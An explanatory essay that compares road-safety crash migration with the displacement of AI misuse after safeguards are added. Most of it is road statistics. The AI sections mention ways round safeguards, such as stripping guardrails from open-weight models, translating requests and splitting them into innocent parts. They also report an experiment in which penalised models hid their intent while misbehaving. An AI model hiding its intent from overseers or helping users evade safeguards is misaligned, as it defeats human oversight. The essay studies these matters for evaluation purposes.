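# Crash migration and the displacement of AI misuse: what road safety research shows, where the comparison fails, and how to detect displacement

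## What is crash migration, and what would its counterpart in AI misuse be?

Road engineers often rebuild a junction because many people have crashed there. They might install traffic signals or turn a crossroads into a roundabout. In the years that follow, the junction has fewer crashes, but crashes on the surrounding roads sometimes increase. If the rebuilding caused the increase, road safety researchers call it crash migration, or "accident migration" in older papers. They have argued over whether it happens since Boyle and Wright reported an apparent case from London in 1984.

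People trying to prevent AI misuse face the same kind of question. If a company trains its AI model to refuse requests for help with fraud, some would-be fraudsters will give up, but others may ask in another language, go to another company's model or turn to a different crime. The company therefore can't use the number of refusals to measure how much fraud the training prevented.

### Blackspots and the four kinds of migration

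A blackspot is a road site with an unusually high recorded number of crashes. The Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics, in its *Evaluation of the Black Spot Program* (1995), found no universally accepted definition. The Australian programme it evaluated, which approved 3,176 projects between 1990 and 1993, accepted any site, length of road or area with a history of casualty crashes. *Crash-Based Identification ('Reactive' Approaches)*, part of the World Road Association's (PIARC) current manual, prefers the terms "high-risk locations" and "sites with potential for safety improvement". A site's recorded crash count can be high partly because of bad luck.

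A treatment is a change that engineers make to reduce harm at a site. The Australian programme had a list of 30 treatments, including new signals, roundabouts and sealed shoulders on country roads.

Crash migration normally means that crashes move to another place. They may increase on the next stretch of road, or in one corner of a large junction while another corner improves. *An investigation into potential migration of run-off-road crashes* is about a simple case in rural Western Australia, where distances are long and fatigue contributes to many crashes. Road treatments there appeared to have reduced the number of vehicles leaving the road, but it was unclear whether they had only delayed those crashes, so that drivers ran off the road further on.

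Crashes can also migrate from one type to another at the same site. The Bureau cites a 1982 study by Short and colleagues of 31 intersections that received traffic signals. Right-angle crashes, in which one vehicle drives into the side of another, fell by 34 per cent. Rear-end and side-swipe crashes rose by 37 per cent and the remaining types by 41 per cent, and the total hardly changed. Such a shift is not necessarily bad. In the Bureau's own pilot sample of 25 treated sites in New South Wales, rear-end crashes rose by 48 per cent, but right-angle crashes fell by 63 per cent and crashes with serious injuries fell by 64 per cent.

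Migration by severity is an increase or decrease in the average severity of crashes, which a count of crashes alone does not show. It often accompanies a change in crash type, because right-angle crashes generally injure people more seriously than rear-end ones.

The last kind, migration to another time, is supported by an anecdote. School buses in Ontario had flashing lights that required traffic in both directions to stop. John Adams, a critic of conventional road safety policy, reported that a bus operator there had seen older children, after years of riding those buses, step off an ordinary charter bus and cross the road without looking. When the Bureau reviewed the subject in 1995, it knew of no empirical evidence for migration over time.

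### From sites to channels

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer requests made in ordinary language. They also include related models that generate images and video. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user's intentional use of such a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder.

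The most common safeguard is refusal training, also called safety fine-tuning. After the model's general training, the developer trains it further on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals or safe answers. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), this method blocks over 95 per cent of unsafe requests on some standard tests. Developers also filter requests and answers, use account checks to establish who is asking, and reserve some models or functions for approved users. Companies look for misuse after it happens, too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm, from influence campaigns to biological misuse, that the company disrupted and then used to strengthen its safeguards.

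How well these layers work depends on how people access the model. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's own interface, so the developer can filter requests and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one whose learned parameters anyone can download, so users can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by editing the code. Removable safeguards may still be worth having, because they can deter opportunists who lack the skill or patience to remove them, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out.

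With these pieces in place, the road terms carry over as follows.

| Road safety | AI misuse |
|---|---|
| Site | Channel: one route to a harmful result, defined by the model, language, format, tool and kind of task |
| Blackspot | Channel with an unusually high recorded amount of misuse |
| Treatment | Safeguard |
| Nearby road | Neighbouring channel: one to which a blocked user could switch at low cost |
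| Exposure: traffic from which crashes can arise | Exposure: use from which misuse can arise |
| Crash migration | Displacement: harm that moves to another channel because the first was blocked |

Two of these rows need care. Road researchers can draw a neighbourhood on a map; one study in Cheshire, England, used the 500 metres of road next to each treated site. Between AI channels, the only distance is how hard it is to switch, which differs from person to person. Translating a request takes seconds. Running an open-weight model at home takes suitable hardware and some skill, so it is close for a programmer and distant for many other people.

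Exposure matters because a rise in incidents may only reflect a rise in use. If a chatbot's users double in a year and its recorded frauds go from 50 to 100, the rate of fraud per user has not changed. Road engineers have the same problem when a treatment sends drivers down other streets. PIARC's *Evaluating Road Safety Infrastructure Interventions* therefore recommends counting traffic throughout the local network before and after any measure likely to change drivers' routes.

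The four kinds of crash migration also have counterparts in AI misuse. A blocked user may go to another model or language (place), ask for help with a different crime (type), settle for something less harmful or try something worse (severity), or wait for the next model (time). An evaluator has to consider all of these possibilities, but this list is not evidence that any of them is common. Unlike drivers, who don't choose their next crash, misusers choose their next route deliberately.

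### Gaps, side effects and people who move

If a safeguard works well in one channel and harm turns up in another, displacement is only one of three possible explanations.

The other channel may always have been weak. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested how much usable help language models would give criminals. The two models that gave the most were open-weight models altered to remove their guardrails. Models also gave more help when a criminal request was split into innocent-looking parts than when it was made openly. Both findings identify coverage gaps, meaning channels where a safeguard is weak, whether or not anyone has moved there. The researchers played the criminals themselves, so their results show where a blocked user could go, but not whether anyone did.

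Alternatively, the safeguard may have changed how the model behaves outside the channel it was meant for. The best-known case is false refusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts a more troubling case from an experiment by Baker and colleagues. When the researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", the models kept misbehaving and hid their intent.

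Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports a side effect that depends on language. He ran 150 simulations in which ten AI agents talked among themselves, and varied how many of them had instructions to behave well. Adding such agents lowered the score on his index of group pathology by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. Fukui notes that earlier research attributed weaker safety outside English to less training, whereas he claims that the intervention itself did harm. The evidence for his claim is narrow. The agents had instructions in their prompts rather than refusal training, and when he repeated the work on three model families, the benefit in English held up but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. No human users took part, so the simulations could not show whether users would move their misuse elsewhere.

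Displacement in the strict sense requires people to move. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image and video models, banned models built to imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that members of the deepfake community then archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site. The ban came first and the people it affected reacted to it, as displacement implies.

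Even so, a safeguard can push legitimate users to another model without displacing any misuse. According to the security vendor ThreatDown, Hugging Face's security staff once asked a commercial model to analyse the logs of an attack on the company. The model's safeguards blocked the request, so the staff switched to an open-weight model. Finding a misuser on a second model also doesn't prove that they left the first, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors who may use different models at different points of one operation.

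The three cases differ in what changes in the other channel when the safeguard takes effect. With a coverage gap, nothing changes. With a side effect, the model there answers the same requests differently. With displacement, the requests change because new people are making them or the same people are making more, though the model's answers can stay the same. The cases also affect one another, because an old gap that nobody used starts to cause harm once a safeguard elsewhere gives people a reason to look for it.

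### Gross and net effect

The gross effect of a treatment is the fall in harm at the treated site or channel. The net effect is what remains of that fall after counting changes everywhere else. Suppose a treatment reduces incidents at one site from 100 a year to 78, a gross fall of 22. If it also raises the combined total at surrounding sites by 10 per cent, from 200 to 220, incidents across the whole area fall from 300 to 298, a net fall of 2.

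The 10 per cent rise at the surrounding sites nearly cancels the 22 per cent fall from the treatment because it applies to a larger base. An 11 per cent rise would have cancelled it entirely. Had the surrounding sites begun with only 50 incidents, a 10 per cent rise would have added 5 and left a net fall of 17. The treatment can also reduce incidents at the surrounding sites, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. If the 200 surrounding incidents had fallen by 10 per cent, the net fall would have been 42, larger than the gross fall of 22.

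The size of the untreated base is a real concern for AI, because any one safeguard covers a few channels and leaves every other model, language and tool within reach untreated. A small rise in misuse across all of them could cancel a large local gain without being noticeable in any one place. The arithmetic also counts every incident equally, which is doubtful given migration by severity. If 20 clumsy scam letters replaced 22 emptied bank accounts, the safeguard would be a considerable success even though the net count fell by only 2.

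Evaluations usually report only the gross effect. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, criticises the usual road safety methods in *Road Safety Engineering Risk Assessment Part 2* (2010) for looking at the treated site and leaving out possible effects at other locations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It shows how a developer could argue that safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and a mathematical model converts that effort into misuse prevented. This is a sensible calculation for a company deciding whether its own product is fit to release, but the result is still a gross effect, because it covers one assistant and leaves out harm that discouraged users go on to do with another.

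### Has anyone made the comparison before?

A brief search of the web and of research preprints found no work that applies crash migration to AI. Some may exist, but the comparison is little used. The closest is Fukui, who likens his Japanese result to risk homeostasis, the much-disputed theory that drivers keep to a target level of risk and so offset the benefit of a safety device by driving more dangerously. That theory concerns why behaviour changes, and Fukui applies it to the AI agents rather than to people looking for another route. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Ralph Nader's safety campaign against the American car industry to argue that a reliable system can still be unsafe, but it does not discuss migration.

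Writers on AI who discuss blocked users mostly call the effect displacement or substitution, or describe it without naming it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that a provider's controls become less effective if users can turn to "less scrupulous service providers". *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses the term "adversary substitution" and models how fast adversaries find a replacement relative to how fast defenders put the technology to use. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes "adjacent substitution" on online platforms, where a rule closes one route but leaves the neighbouring one open, producing the appearance of compliance. The paper proposes this as a mechanism and does not measure how often it occurs.

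"Displacement" also has a technical sense that can mislead anyone searching the literature. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "harm displacement" to mean a shift in a model's internal representation of a request, not a movement of users. The shift occurs when the same request arrives as a command to a software tool instead of as conversation.

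## Did crashes really move, or did the statistics make it look that way?

The dispute began with a London study by Boyle and Wright, who examined 133 blackspots in 16 boroughs where engineers had made changes between 1975 and 1978. According to a summary by the Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics (BTCE), crashes at the treated sites fell by 22 per cent over three years. On the roads and junctions immediately around those sites, crashes rose by 10 per cent after adjustment for the general trend. Across the 16 boroughs, excluding the treated sites, they rose by only 0.6 per cent.

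Crashes rose mainly near the treated sites. If London's roads had become more dangerous in general in those years, crashes should have risen everywhere, so Boyle and Wright concluded that the treatments were responsible. They suggested that a near miss at a bad junction makes a driver careful for the next few streets, and that fewer drivers leave the junction on their guard once engineers have fixed it.

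Commercial Motor's *Do accidents move down the road* (1984) compared the finding to a corset, which only pushes the unwanted bulk somewhere else, and reported that Ken Huddart, chief traffic engineer of the Greater London Council, thought the evidence too thin. Huddart's *Accident Migration* (1984) separated treatments that drivers could see from those they could not, and found apparent migration in both groups. Drivers can hardly relax because of an improvement they haven't noticed, so he suspected the statistical analysis. But Boyle and Wright's explanation rested on near misses, and an invisible treatment that prevents crashes presumably prevents near misses too, so his evidence weakens their explanation less than it seems to. Other critics soon gave much stronger reasons to suspect the statistics.

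### How luck can look like a cure

A blackspot's unusually high crash count is partly bad luck, which rarely repeats. The next count therefore tends to be closer to average even if nobody changes the road, an effect called regression to the mean.

BTCE illustrates regression to the mean with crash counts from two consecutive years for 20,762 one-kilometre sections of highway in Ontario. Crashes across the network rose slightly, from an average of 0.707 per section in the first year to 0.746 in the second. Yet the 791 sections that had three crashes in the first year averaged only 1.84 in the second, a fall of 39 per cent. The 12,859 sections with no crashes in the first year averaged 0.40 in the second. Weather, road conditions and policing may have changed between the two years, but BTCE thinks such changes are unlikely to fully explain such a large and consistent pattern.

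Most sections with three crashes did not have three every year. Many were quiet sections that had more crashes than usual that year. Some dangerous sections must also have had fewer crashes than usual and recorded only three, but these were outnumbered because Ontario had far more quiet sections than dangerous ones.

Persaud and Hauer published a formula in 1984 that predicts the size of the effect. Write N(k) for the number of sites that had k crashes in the first period. The expected number of crashes at each of those sites in an equally long second period, if nobody treats them, is

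(k + 1) × N(k + 1) / N(k)

For the Ontario sections with three crashes, k is 3. There were 374 sections with four crashes, so the formula gives 4 × 374 / 791, or 1.89. The actual average was 1.84.

It may seem odd that the sections with four crashes should predict the future of the sections with three. The reason lies in the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If a site has a true average of m crashes a year, the probability that it has exactly k is

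P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Multiplying both sides by m and rearranging gives

m × P(k) = (k + 1) × P(k + 1)

If we add this equation up over all the sites, each with its own m, the left side becomes the number of crashes to expect next year at the sites that had k this year, and the right side becomes the number to expect this year at the sites that have k + 1. The 791 sections with three crashes should therefore have about 1,496 crashes in total next year, which is how many the 374 sections with four crashes had this year. The formula needs no assumption about how danger varies from one site to another.

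| Crashes in first year | Number of sections | Predicted average in second year | Actual average in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,859 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4,457 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1,884 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 791 | 1.89 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 374 | 2.14 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 160 | 3.56 | 3.21 |
| 6 | 95 | 4.57 | 3.70 |
| 7 | 62 | 4.26 | 4.97 |

The predictions get less accurate towards the bottom of the table because few sections had that many crashes. They are still much better than assuming, as a simple before-and-after study does, that a section with seven crashes would have had seven again.

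Vogelesang (1997), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Road Safety Research*, repeats a joke about these data. If the ministry had hired a shaman to pray for the sections with seven or more crashes, his prayers would have appeared to reduce crashes there by about 30 per cent.

British figures are similar. Nicholson and Tight (1989), in *Accident Analysis and Prevention*, look at 34 roundabout approaches that each had five or more crashes in one year. Crashes at these approaches fell from 261 to 202 the next year, before anyone had treated the sites. A useless treatment between the two years would have seemed to prevent 23 per cent of the crashes.

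The size of the effect depends on how engineers choose the sites. Wright and Boyle later put it at 5 to 30 per cent for sites with crash counts that normally lead to treatment. Brude and Larsson found falls of 50 to 60 per cent in injury crashes at unaltered rural junctions in Sweden. But in Melbourne, Nguyen estimated a bias of less than 2 per cent in two groups of junctions that received new or coordinated traffic signals. He concluded that the correction can be a low priority where safety is only one of several reasons for choosing a site.

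### Why the neighbours would rise

Regression to the mean can also raise crash counts. Stein pointed out in 1984 that if the treated sites had been unlucky, the sites around them might have been lucky, in which case the counts at those surrounding sites would rise again afterwards. This rise would happen without any crashes moving from the treated sites.

McGuigan estimated the size of this effect in 1985, using 10,011 injury crashes from the Lothian region of Scotland. According to Vogelesang, McGuigan showed that regression alone should produce a fall of about 25 per cent at treated sites and a rise of about 10 per cent at the sites bordering them. These figures are close to the 22 and 10 per cent from London. McGuigan concluded that regression accounted for some, and possibly most, of the apparent migration.

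This objection could also weaken the case for blackspot treatment. If luck explains the rise in crashes at the neighbouring sites, it may also explain much of the fall at the treated ones. An evaluator who corrects for luck at the neighbouring sites must therefore do the same at the treated sites.

Boyle and Wright replied that McGuigan had wrongly assumed engineers would treat every site above a certain number of crashes, when in practice they treat only a small proportion. They argued that many of the untreated neighbouring sites in London must therefore also have had high crash counts, which do not generally tend to rise.

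Stein's argument explains why crashes would rise a little at untreated sites in general, but not why they would rise more at sites next to a blackspot. In London, they rose 10 per cent at those neighbouring sites, against 0.6 per cent at the other untreated sites.

Maher supplied the missing reason in 1987. His argument starts with traffic, the best single predictor of how many crashes a site will have. Most vehicles that pass through one junction also pass through the next, so adjacent junctions tend to have similar traffic and therefore similar true crash rates, a pattern statisticians call spatial correlation.

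Suppose a council treats every junction that has more than ten crashes in a given period. Two adjacent junctions, A and B, each average eight crashes per period over the long run, but by chance A has 11 this time and B has 5. The council therefore treats A but not B, and the treatment has no effect. In the next period, both junctions should have about eight crashes. If each has eight, A's total will have fallen by 27 per cent and B's will have risen by 60 per cent, and it will look as if three crashes had moved from A to B.

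The council's selection of sites makes this pattern common. B is an untreated neighbour only because its recorded count was too low to qualify for treatment. But it shares traffic with the dangerous junction next to it, so its true rate is probably high. In Maher's notation, m is the true rate and y the recorded count, and the expected proportional change at the neighbour is (m − y) / y. This is positive when m is greater than y, and the selection concentrates such sites around the treated ones. In a quiet district, most sites with low counts also have low true rates, so their counts are unlikely to rise much.

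Nicholson and Tight attribute the rise in crash counts at untreated sites to the authority's mistakes in choosing which sites to treat. An authority that treats every site with a count above a threshold will treat some fairly safe sites that were unlucky and miss some dangerous sites that were lucky. Among the sites it classifies correctly, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. In the next period, the wrongly treated sites lower the average for treated sites, and the wrongly neglected ones raise the average for untreated sites.

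Maher tested his argument by simulating crash counts for imaginary sites with correlated true rates. He treated none of the sites, then looked at the neighbours of those a council would have chosen to treat. Vogelesang reports that the apparent migration still exceeded 10 per cent, as it had in London.

This showed only that chance could have produced Boyle and Wright's result. Whether it did depends on how similar adjacent sites are. In a further paper in 1990, Maher accepted that simulation had its limits and used a mathematical model instead, but BTCE notes that researchers still had to estimate the strength of the correlation between adjacent sites.

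### Correcting for luck

To separate migration from chance, an evaluator has to estimate how many crashes each site would have had without the treatment. The usual tool is the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own crash record with the records of similar sites. Elvik (2007), in *State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management and safety analysis*, judged it the best available approach to finding hazardous locations because it accounts for the possibility that a high count is partly due to chance. Evaluators use it for the same reason.

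In its simplest form the estimate is a weighted average:

expected crashes = w × (average of similar sites) + (1 − w) × (the site's own count)

The weight w is the average count of the similar sites divided by the variance of their counts, which measures how widely the counts are spread. If all the sites were equally dangerous and their counts differed only by luck, the Poisson distribution would make the variance equal to the average. Then w would be 1, and the site's own record would not affect the estimate. If the sites really differ in danger, their counts spread more widely, so w is smaller and the site's own record affects the estimate more.

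In the Ontario data, the average is 0.707 and the variance is roughly 1.7, so w is about 0.42. For a section with three crashes, the estimate is 0.42 × 0.707 + 0.58 × 3, or about 2.0. The simpler formula came a little closer to the actual 1.84, but the weighted average is steadier when an evaluator has only a few sites with a given count.

The same calculation works for neighbouring untreated junctions. If one had five crashes and similar junctions average eight, the method predicts more than five for the next period, so only a rise beyond that prediction would be evidence of migration.

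The estimate then depends on which sites are treated as "similar". If the evaluator had compared the Ontario section with a group of busier roads, with an average of 2 and a variance of 4, the estimate would have been 2.5 instead of 2.0. If the section then had two crashes in the year after a treatment, the estimate of 2.0 would imply that the treatment did nothing, while the estimate of 2.5 would imply that it prevented a fifth of the crashes. Elvik showed in 1988 that changing the definition of the comparison group could produce a wide range of answers. Hauer pointed out a more basic difficulty. Engineers generally treat a site because they have found a fault there that they can correct, so treated sites may differ from untreated ones even when their crash counts are the same.

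A controlled experiment would settle the matter. Researchers could choose sites for treatment, leave a random half untreated, and compare the two groups. BTCE thought delaying treatment at the untreated sites would be hard to justify ethically. Wright and colleagues noted in 1988 that nobody had ever tested the statistical corrections this way. Experiments are still rare in road safety. *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies* (Elvik, 2021) found that most of them show no effect of the safety measure, and suggests that such results could discourage people from running more.

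### The tests

Several researchers nevertheless tried to find out whether migration survives the correction, and most of what they found comes from BTCE's review.

Between 1968 and 1972, Philadelphia added stop signs at 222 junctions where only one of the two streets had them, so that traffic from every direction had to stop. Ebbecke reported in 1976 that crashes at these junctions fell by about half but that the total for the whole area did not, so the crashes were "rearranged rather than reduced". The city had chosen the junctions under public pressure, which suggests that they had recently had unusually many crashes and that the number might have fallen anyway. In 1987 Persaud used a group of untreated junctions to estimate what would have happened without the new signs. Even after this correction, most of the crashes eliminated at the converted junctions seemed to have moved to the unconverted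 ones.

This is the most striking result in the literature, but it may not apply widely. When a city converts many junctions to all-way stops, drivers may start to expect cross traffic to stop at the junctions it has not converted. Few other treatments would mislead drivers in that way. Persaud also corrected for luck only at the converted junctions. Maher's argument, published the same year, is about luck at the unconverted ones, where some of the rise could still be regression to the mean.

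Results elsewhere were mixed. In the Charlottenburg district of Berlin, Kahrmann found that area-wide measures to restrain traffic reduced crashes there without increasing them in neighboring areas. Levine and colleagues studied two southern California freeways where engineers had added a lane by removing the inner shoulder. The study found statistically significant migration in Los Angeles and none in Orange County.

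Loveday and Jarrett tested Maher's explanation in 1991. They reasoned that if the apparent migration came from luck, crashes should also appear to migrate away from untreated high-crash sites. If the treatments caused it, the effect should be stronger around treated sites. The untreated sites served the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. They compared the two kinds of site in two outer London boroughs, Barnet and Brent, and found some signs of real migration from treated sites in Brent, but not enough to decide the question.

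They also checked whether adjacent sites were similar enough for Maher's argument to work. Simulations suggested that they plausibly could be. But in Boyle and Wright's data, they found no clear relationship between how similar adjacent sites were and how large the apparent migration was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that similarity explains the migration. *Spatial modelling of road accident data* (1992) describes further measurements of this similarity in the same London data and in a new set from Birmingham.

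Mountain and Fawaz made the most thorough attempt, using data on engineering work on main roads in Cheshire between 1977 and 1987. In 1989 they had reported, as a preliminary result, that crashes across the whole network increased after the work. In 1992 they reanalysed the data. They looked at the 500 metres of road adjoining each treated site, estimated how many crashes to expect there, and allowed for yearly changes in crash totals. They also separated successful treatments from failed ones. If a successful treatment pushes crashes outwards, a failed one might draw them in, and averaging the two could hide the effect.

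They found about 0.2 extra crashes a year around each treated site. The increase was within 200 metres of the site in the first year and extended to the full 500 metres over the first two years, so it may later have spread beyond the area they studied. In another paper that year, Fawaz and Mountain (1992) concluded that regression to the mean can create an illusion of migration but does not explain all that they observed.

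An increase of 0.2 crashes a year is far too small to notice at any one site, but over 100 sites it would add 20 crashes a year, which is enough to matter. A modest error in the prediction could also produce an increase this small, and the prediction depended on the choice of similar sites. However, such an error would not obviously explain why the affected area grew over time.

Small crash counts make migration hard to detect. *BITRE's Evaluation of the National Black Spot Program* (2012), published by BTCE's successor, explains that a Poisson count with an average of m has a standard deviation of √m. A before-and-after comparison involves two such counts, so a true rise of 10 per cent reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance only when the earlier period has about 800 crashes. Even the worst blackspots have only a handful a year. For this reason Evans, another road safety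 researcher, doubted that anyone would ever find convincing evidence of migration.

In 1995, BTCE judged that migration was probably real, but that the studies had not settled the question. That seems fair given the evidence at the time.

### What remains of the benefit

Two years later, Elvik examined how the estimated benefit of treatment changes as evaluations improve. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2012) summarise his analysis of 36 before-and-after studies in *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*. Studies that corrected for no distorting factors reported that crashes fell by 50 to 90 per cent. The more factors a study corrected for, the smaller the fall it reported. Studies that corrected for general trends, regression to the mean and migration found no statistically significant effect.

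The last group of studies is too weak to show that migration cancels the whole benefit of treating blackspots. BTCE's review, only two years older, found fewer than ten studies of migration of any kind, so very few of Elvik's 36 can have measured it. A small group of studies may have too few crashes for a real effect to be statistically significant. The decline from one group to the next is better evidence, and it shows that much of the success engineers used to report came from how they evaluated it.

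Later work suggests that a good part of the local benefit is real. De Pauw and colleagues evaluated 134 junctions in Flanders that the government had redesigned between 2004 and 2007. The government had picked its blackspots from the crash records of 1997 to 1999, so the researchers counted crashes only from 2000 onward. This removed most of the distortion caused by choosing junctions after unusually bad years. They also applied an empirical Bayes correction based on traffic volumes, and compared the junctions with 211 others still awaiting treatment and with Flanders as a whole. Injury crashes had fallen by 24 to 27 per cent, and crashes with serious or fatal injuries by 40 to 52 per cent.

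These are gross effects, however, because the researchers counted only crashes within 100 metres of each junction. In Cheshire, much of the increase lay further out than that, so even a study that corrects carefully for luck can fail to show whether crashes migrated.

If an evaluator uses the streets around a treated site as the comparison group, any crashes that migrate to those streets make the treatment look more effective. With the London figures, crashes fall to 78 per cent of their earlier level at a treated site and rise to 110 per cent at its neighbours. Measured against the neighbours, the 22 per cent fall becomes a 29 per cent fall.

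Evaluators have not always avoided these traps, even when they knew about them. Elvik (2017) writes that researchers did not fully understand the importance of regression to the mean until about 1980, so a substantial part of what they believed before then may rest on uncorrected studies. The problem continued after 1980. The statisticians whose review BITRE published could not tell how far the 1995 Australian evaluation had taken regression into account, although it had an appendix on the subject. They found no sign of a correction in the next national evaluation, from 2001.

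In 2010 Austroads reviewed the research on crash migration and found it methodologically flawed and inconclusive. Austroads considered migration most plausible where a treatment sends traffic onto other roads, and left open whether other apparent migration was real or a product of reverse regression to the mean. Finding out would take an enormous investment, which neither the researchers nor Austroads thought worthwhile. They advised engineers to keep the possibility of migration in mind when planning a project. None of the later studies discussed here has overturned the review's conclusion, and the Flemish evaluation, though strong, did not test for migration.

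### Safeguards introduced after a spike

AI companies often strengthen their safeguards after something has gone wrong, as Anthropic does with the operations it disrupts. If they do so because recorded misuse was unusually high, the statistical problem is the same as with a blackspot.

Suppose a company usually records about 25 fraud attempts a month in Portuguese and about 24 in Spanish. One month it records 40 in Portuguese and 18 in Spanish. It adds a filter for Portuguese, and the next month's figures are 26 and 24. Both figures have returned to normal, so the filter may have done nothing, but the company might report that the filter cut Portuguese attempts by 14 and displaced 6 of them into Spanish.

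Maher's argument applies to AI misuse if neighbouring channels have similar long-run rates of misuse, for instance because the same kinds of people use them. A channel next to one with a spike will then often have a high long-run rate too. If its count was low in the month when the company chose where to act, the count will probably rise.

The problem is worse for misuse in one respect, because the Poisson model assumes that events are independent and attempts at misuse often are not. A single gang can send hundreds of requests in a week and then stop because it has what it wanted, has run out of money or has been arrested. Attempts would then fall much faster than the Ontario formula predicts, and in a before-and-after comparison the whole drop would look like the filter's effect. An empirical Bayes estimate can allow for counts that vary this widely, but it needs a stable record from many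 similar channels, which companies may not have because they replace their models every few months.

The reason for introducing a safeguard therefore affects how to evaluate it. If a company adds a filter because its testers found a weakness, or on a date fixed in advance, there may have been no spike in misuse for the figures to fall back from. Melbourne was similar, because safety was only one reason for choosing the junctions. If a spike did prompt the filter, the company can leave it out of the "before" period, as the Flemish researchers did. It can also apply Loveday and Jarrett's test by checking whether misuse in neighbouring channels rose after earlier spikes when it changed nothing. If it did, a rise after a new filter is no evidence of displacement.

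## What makes crashes rise nearby when they do?

Crashes could move from a treated site to nearby roads for several reasons, and where they move would depend on the reason. Drivers who avoid a treated road may crash on the street they use instead. Drivers who slow down for a speed camera may crash a mile later, after speeding up again. The early London figures combined many treatments and did not separate any such effects from regression to the mean, so studies of a single kind of treatment are more informative.

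### Traffic takes another route

Austroads considered migration most plausible where a treatment sends traffic onto other roads. There has since been a large test of this in London, where 113 low traffic neighbourhoods opened between 2015 and 2024. These are groups of residential streets where barriers or cameras stop motorists from taking a short cut. Drivers can still go around them on what researchers call the boundary roads, so any displaced crashes should appear there.

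Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues (2025), in *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries*, counted police-recorded injuries on each stretch of road from 2012 to mid-2024, using a method set out in *Road Traffic Injuries and LTNs in London*. The same team then published *Removing Through-traffic on Minor Roads Reduces Road Danger at Junctions*, on junctions between side streets and main roads. The table gives the team's estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

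| Place | All injuries | Deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the neighbourhoods | −35% (−40 to −29) | −37% (−48 to −24) |
| Boundary roads | −2% (−5 to +2) | 0% (−7 to +8) |
| Boundary junctions with a closed-off side street | −14% (−21 to −8) | −10% (−23 to +5) |
| Other boundary junctions | +0.6% (−5 to +7) | +3% (−9 to +17) |

Councils later removed 27 of the schemes, typically after protests, a hostile consultation or a change of political leadership. Injuries inside those neighbourhoods returned to their earlier level, which is strong evidence that the schemes had caused the fall. Regression to the mean might explain a fall after some bad years, but it is unlikely to explain a matching rise after councils removed the schemes.

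A small percentage rise in injuries on busy boundary roads can cancel a large percentage fall on the quieter streets inside. For all injuries, the upper end of the interval is a 2 per cent rise, which would cancel the 35 per cent fall only if the boundary roads had begun with more than 17 times as many injuries as the streets inside. For deaths and serious injuries, the upper end is an 8 per cent rise, which would cancel the fall if the boundary roads had begun with about five times as many. The case against migration is therefore good for injuries overall but weaker for deaths and serious injuries.

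The junction figures help to explain why the boundary roads did no worse. Vehicles turning in and out of side streets often hit cyclists and motorcyclists, and closing a side street to through traffic removes many of those turns. Some boundary-road junctions therefore became safer too, a diffusion of benefits that could hide a little migration at others. Any migration most likely happened in Outer London, where casualties at boundary junctions without a closed-off side street rose by an estimated 10 per cent (interval −1 to +22) after schemes introduced since 2020. Researchers examined so many subgroups that one result like this could easily be due to chance.

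Two earlier studies also found no change on boundary roads. *The impact of introducing low traffic neighbourhoods on road traffic injuries* (Laverty, Aldred and Goodman) covered the borough of Waltham Forest, and Goodman, Laverty and colleagues (2021) covered schemes introduced across London in 2020. All three studies share researchers, police data and some of the schemes, so the earlier two add less support than independent studies would.

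Diverted traffic may also do less harm on a main road than on a side street. *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) uses a formula for British main roads in which the number of crashes is proportional to traffic raised to the power 0.6, so crashes increase more slowly than traffic. Suppose a side street with 1 million vehicles a year and a main road with 8 million both follow this formula, with the same constant. If half a million vehicles move from the side street to the main road, crashes fall by 34 per cent on the side street and rise by just under 4 per cent on the main road. The main road gains fewer than half as many crashes as the side street loses. Real side streets may follow a different formula, but the example suggests that the direction of the diversion matters, since traffic that leaves a main road for quiet streets would, by the same arithmetic, add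 more crashes than it removes.

Speed cameras may raise crashes nearby by diverting drivers to other routes. Mountain and colleagues studied 62 cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. After correcting for national trends and regression to the mean, they found that injury crashes within 500 metres of the cameras fell by 25 per cent. They attributed 5 percentage points of that fall to drivers who had switched to other routes. The diversion is well supported, but its effect on crashes on those routes is unknown because the researchers had no crash records for them.

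### Drivers speed up once they are past

A fixed camera checks speed at one point, so drivers can brake just before it and accelerate just after, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. British policy may have encouraged this. In 2001 the government announced that cameras had to be easy to see, with yellow housings, and critics objected that it was telling motorists to obey the limit only at the cameras.

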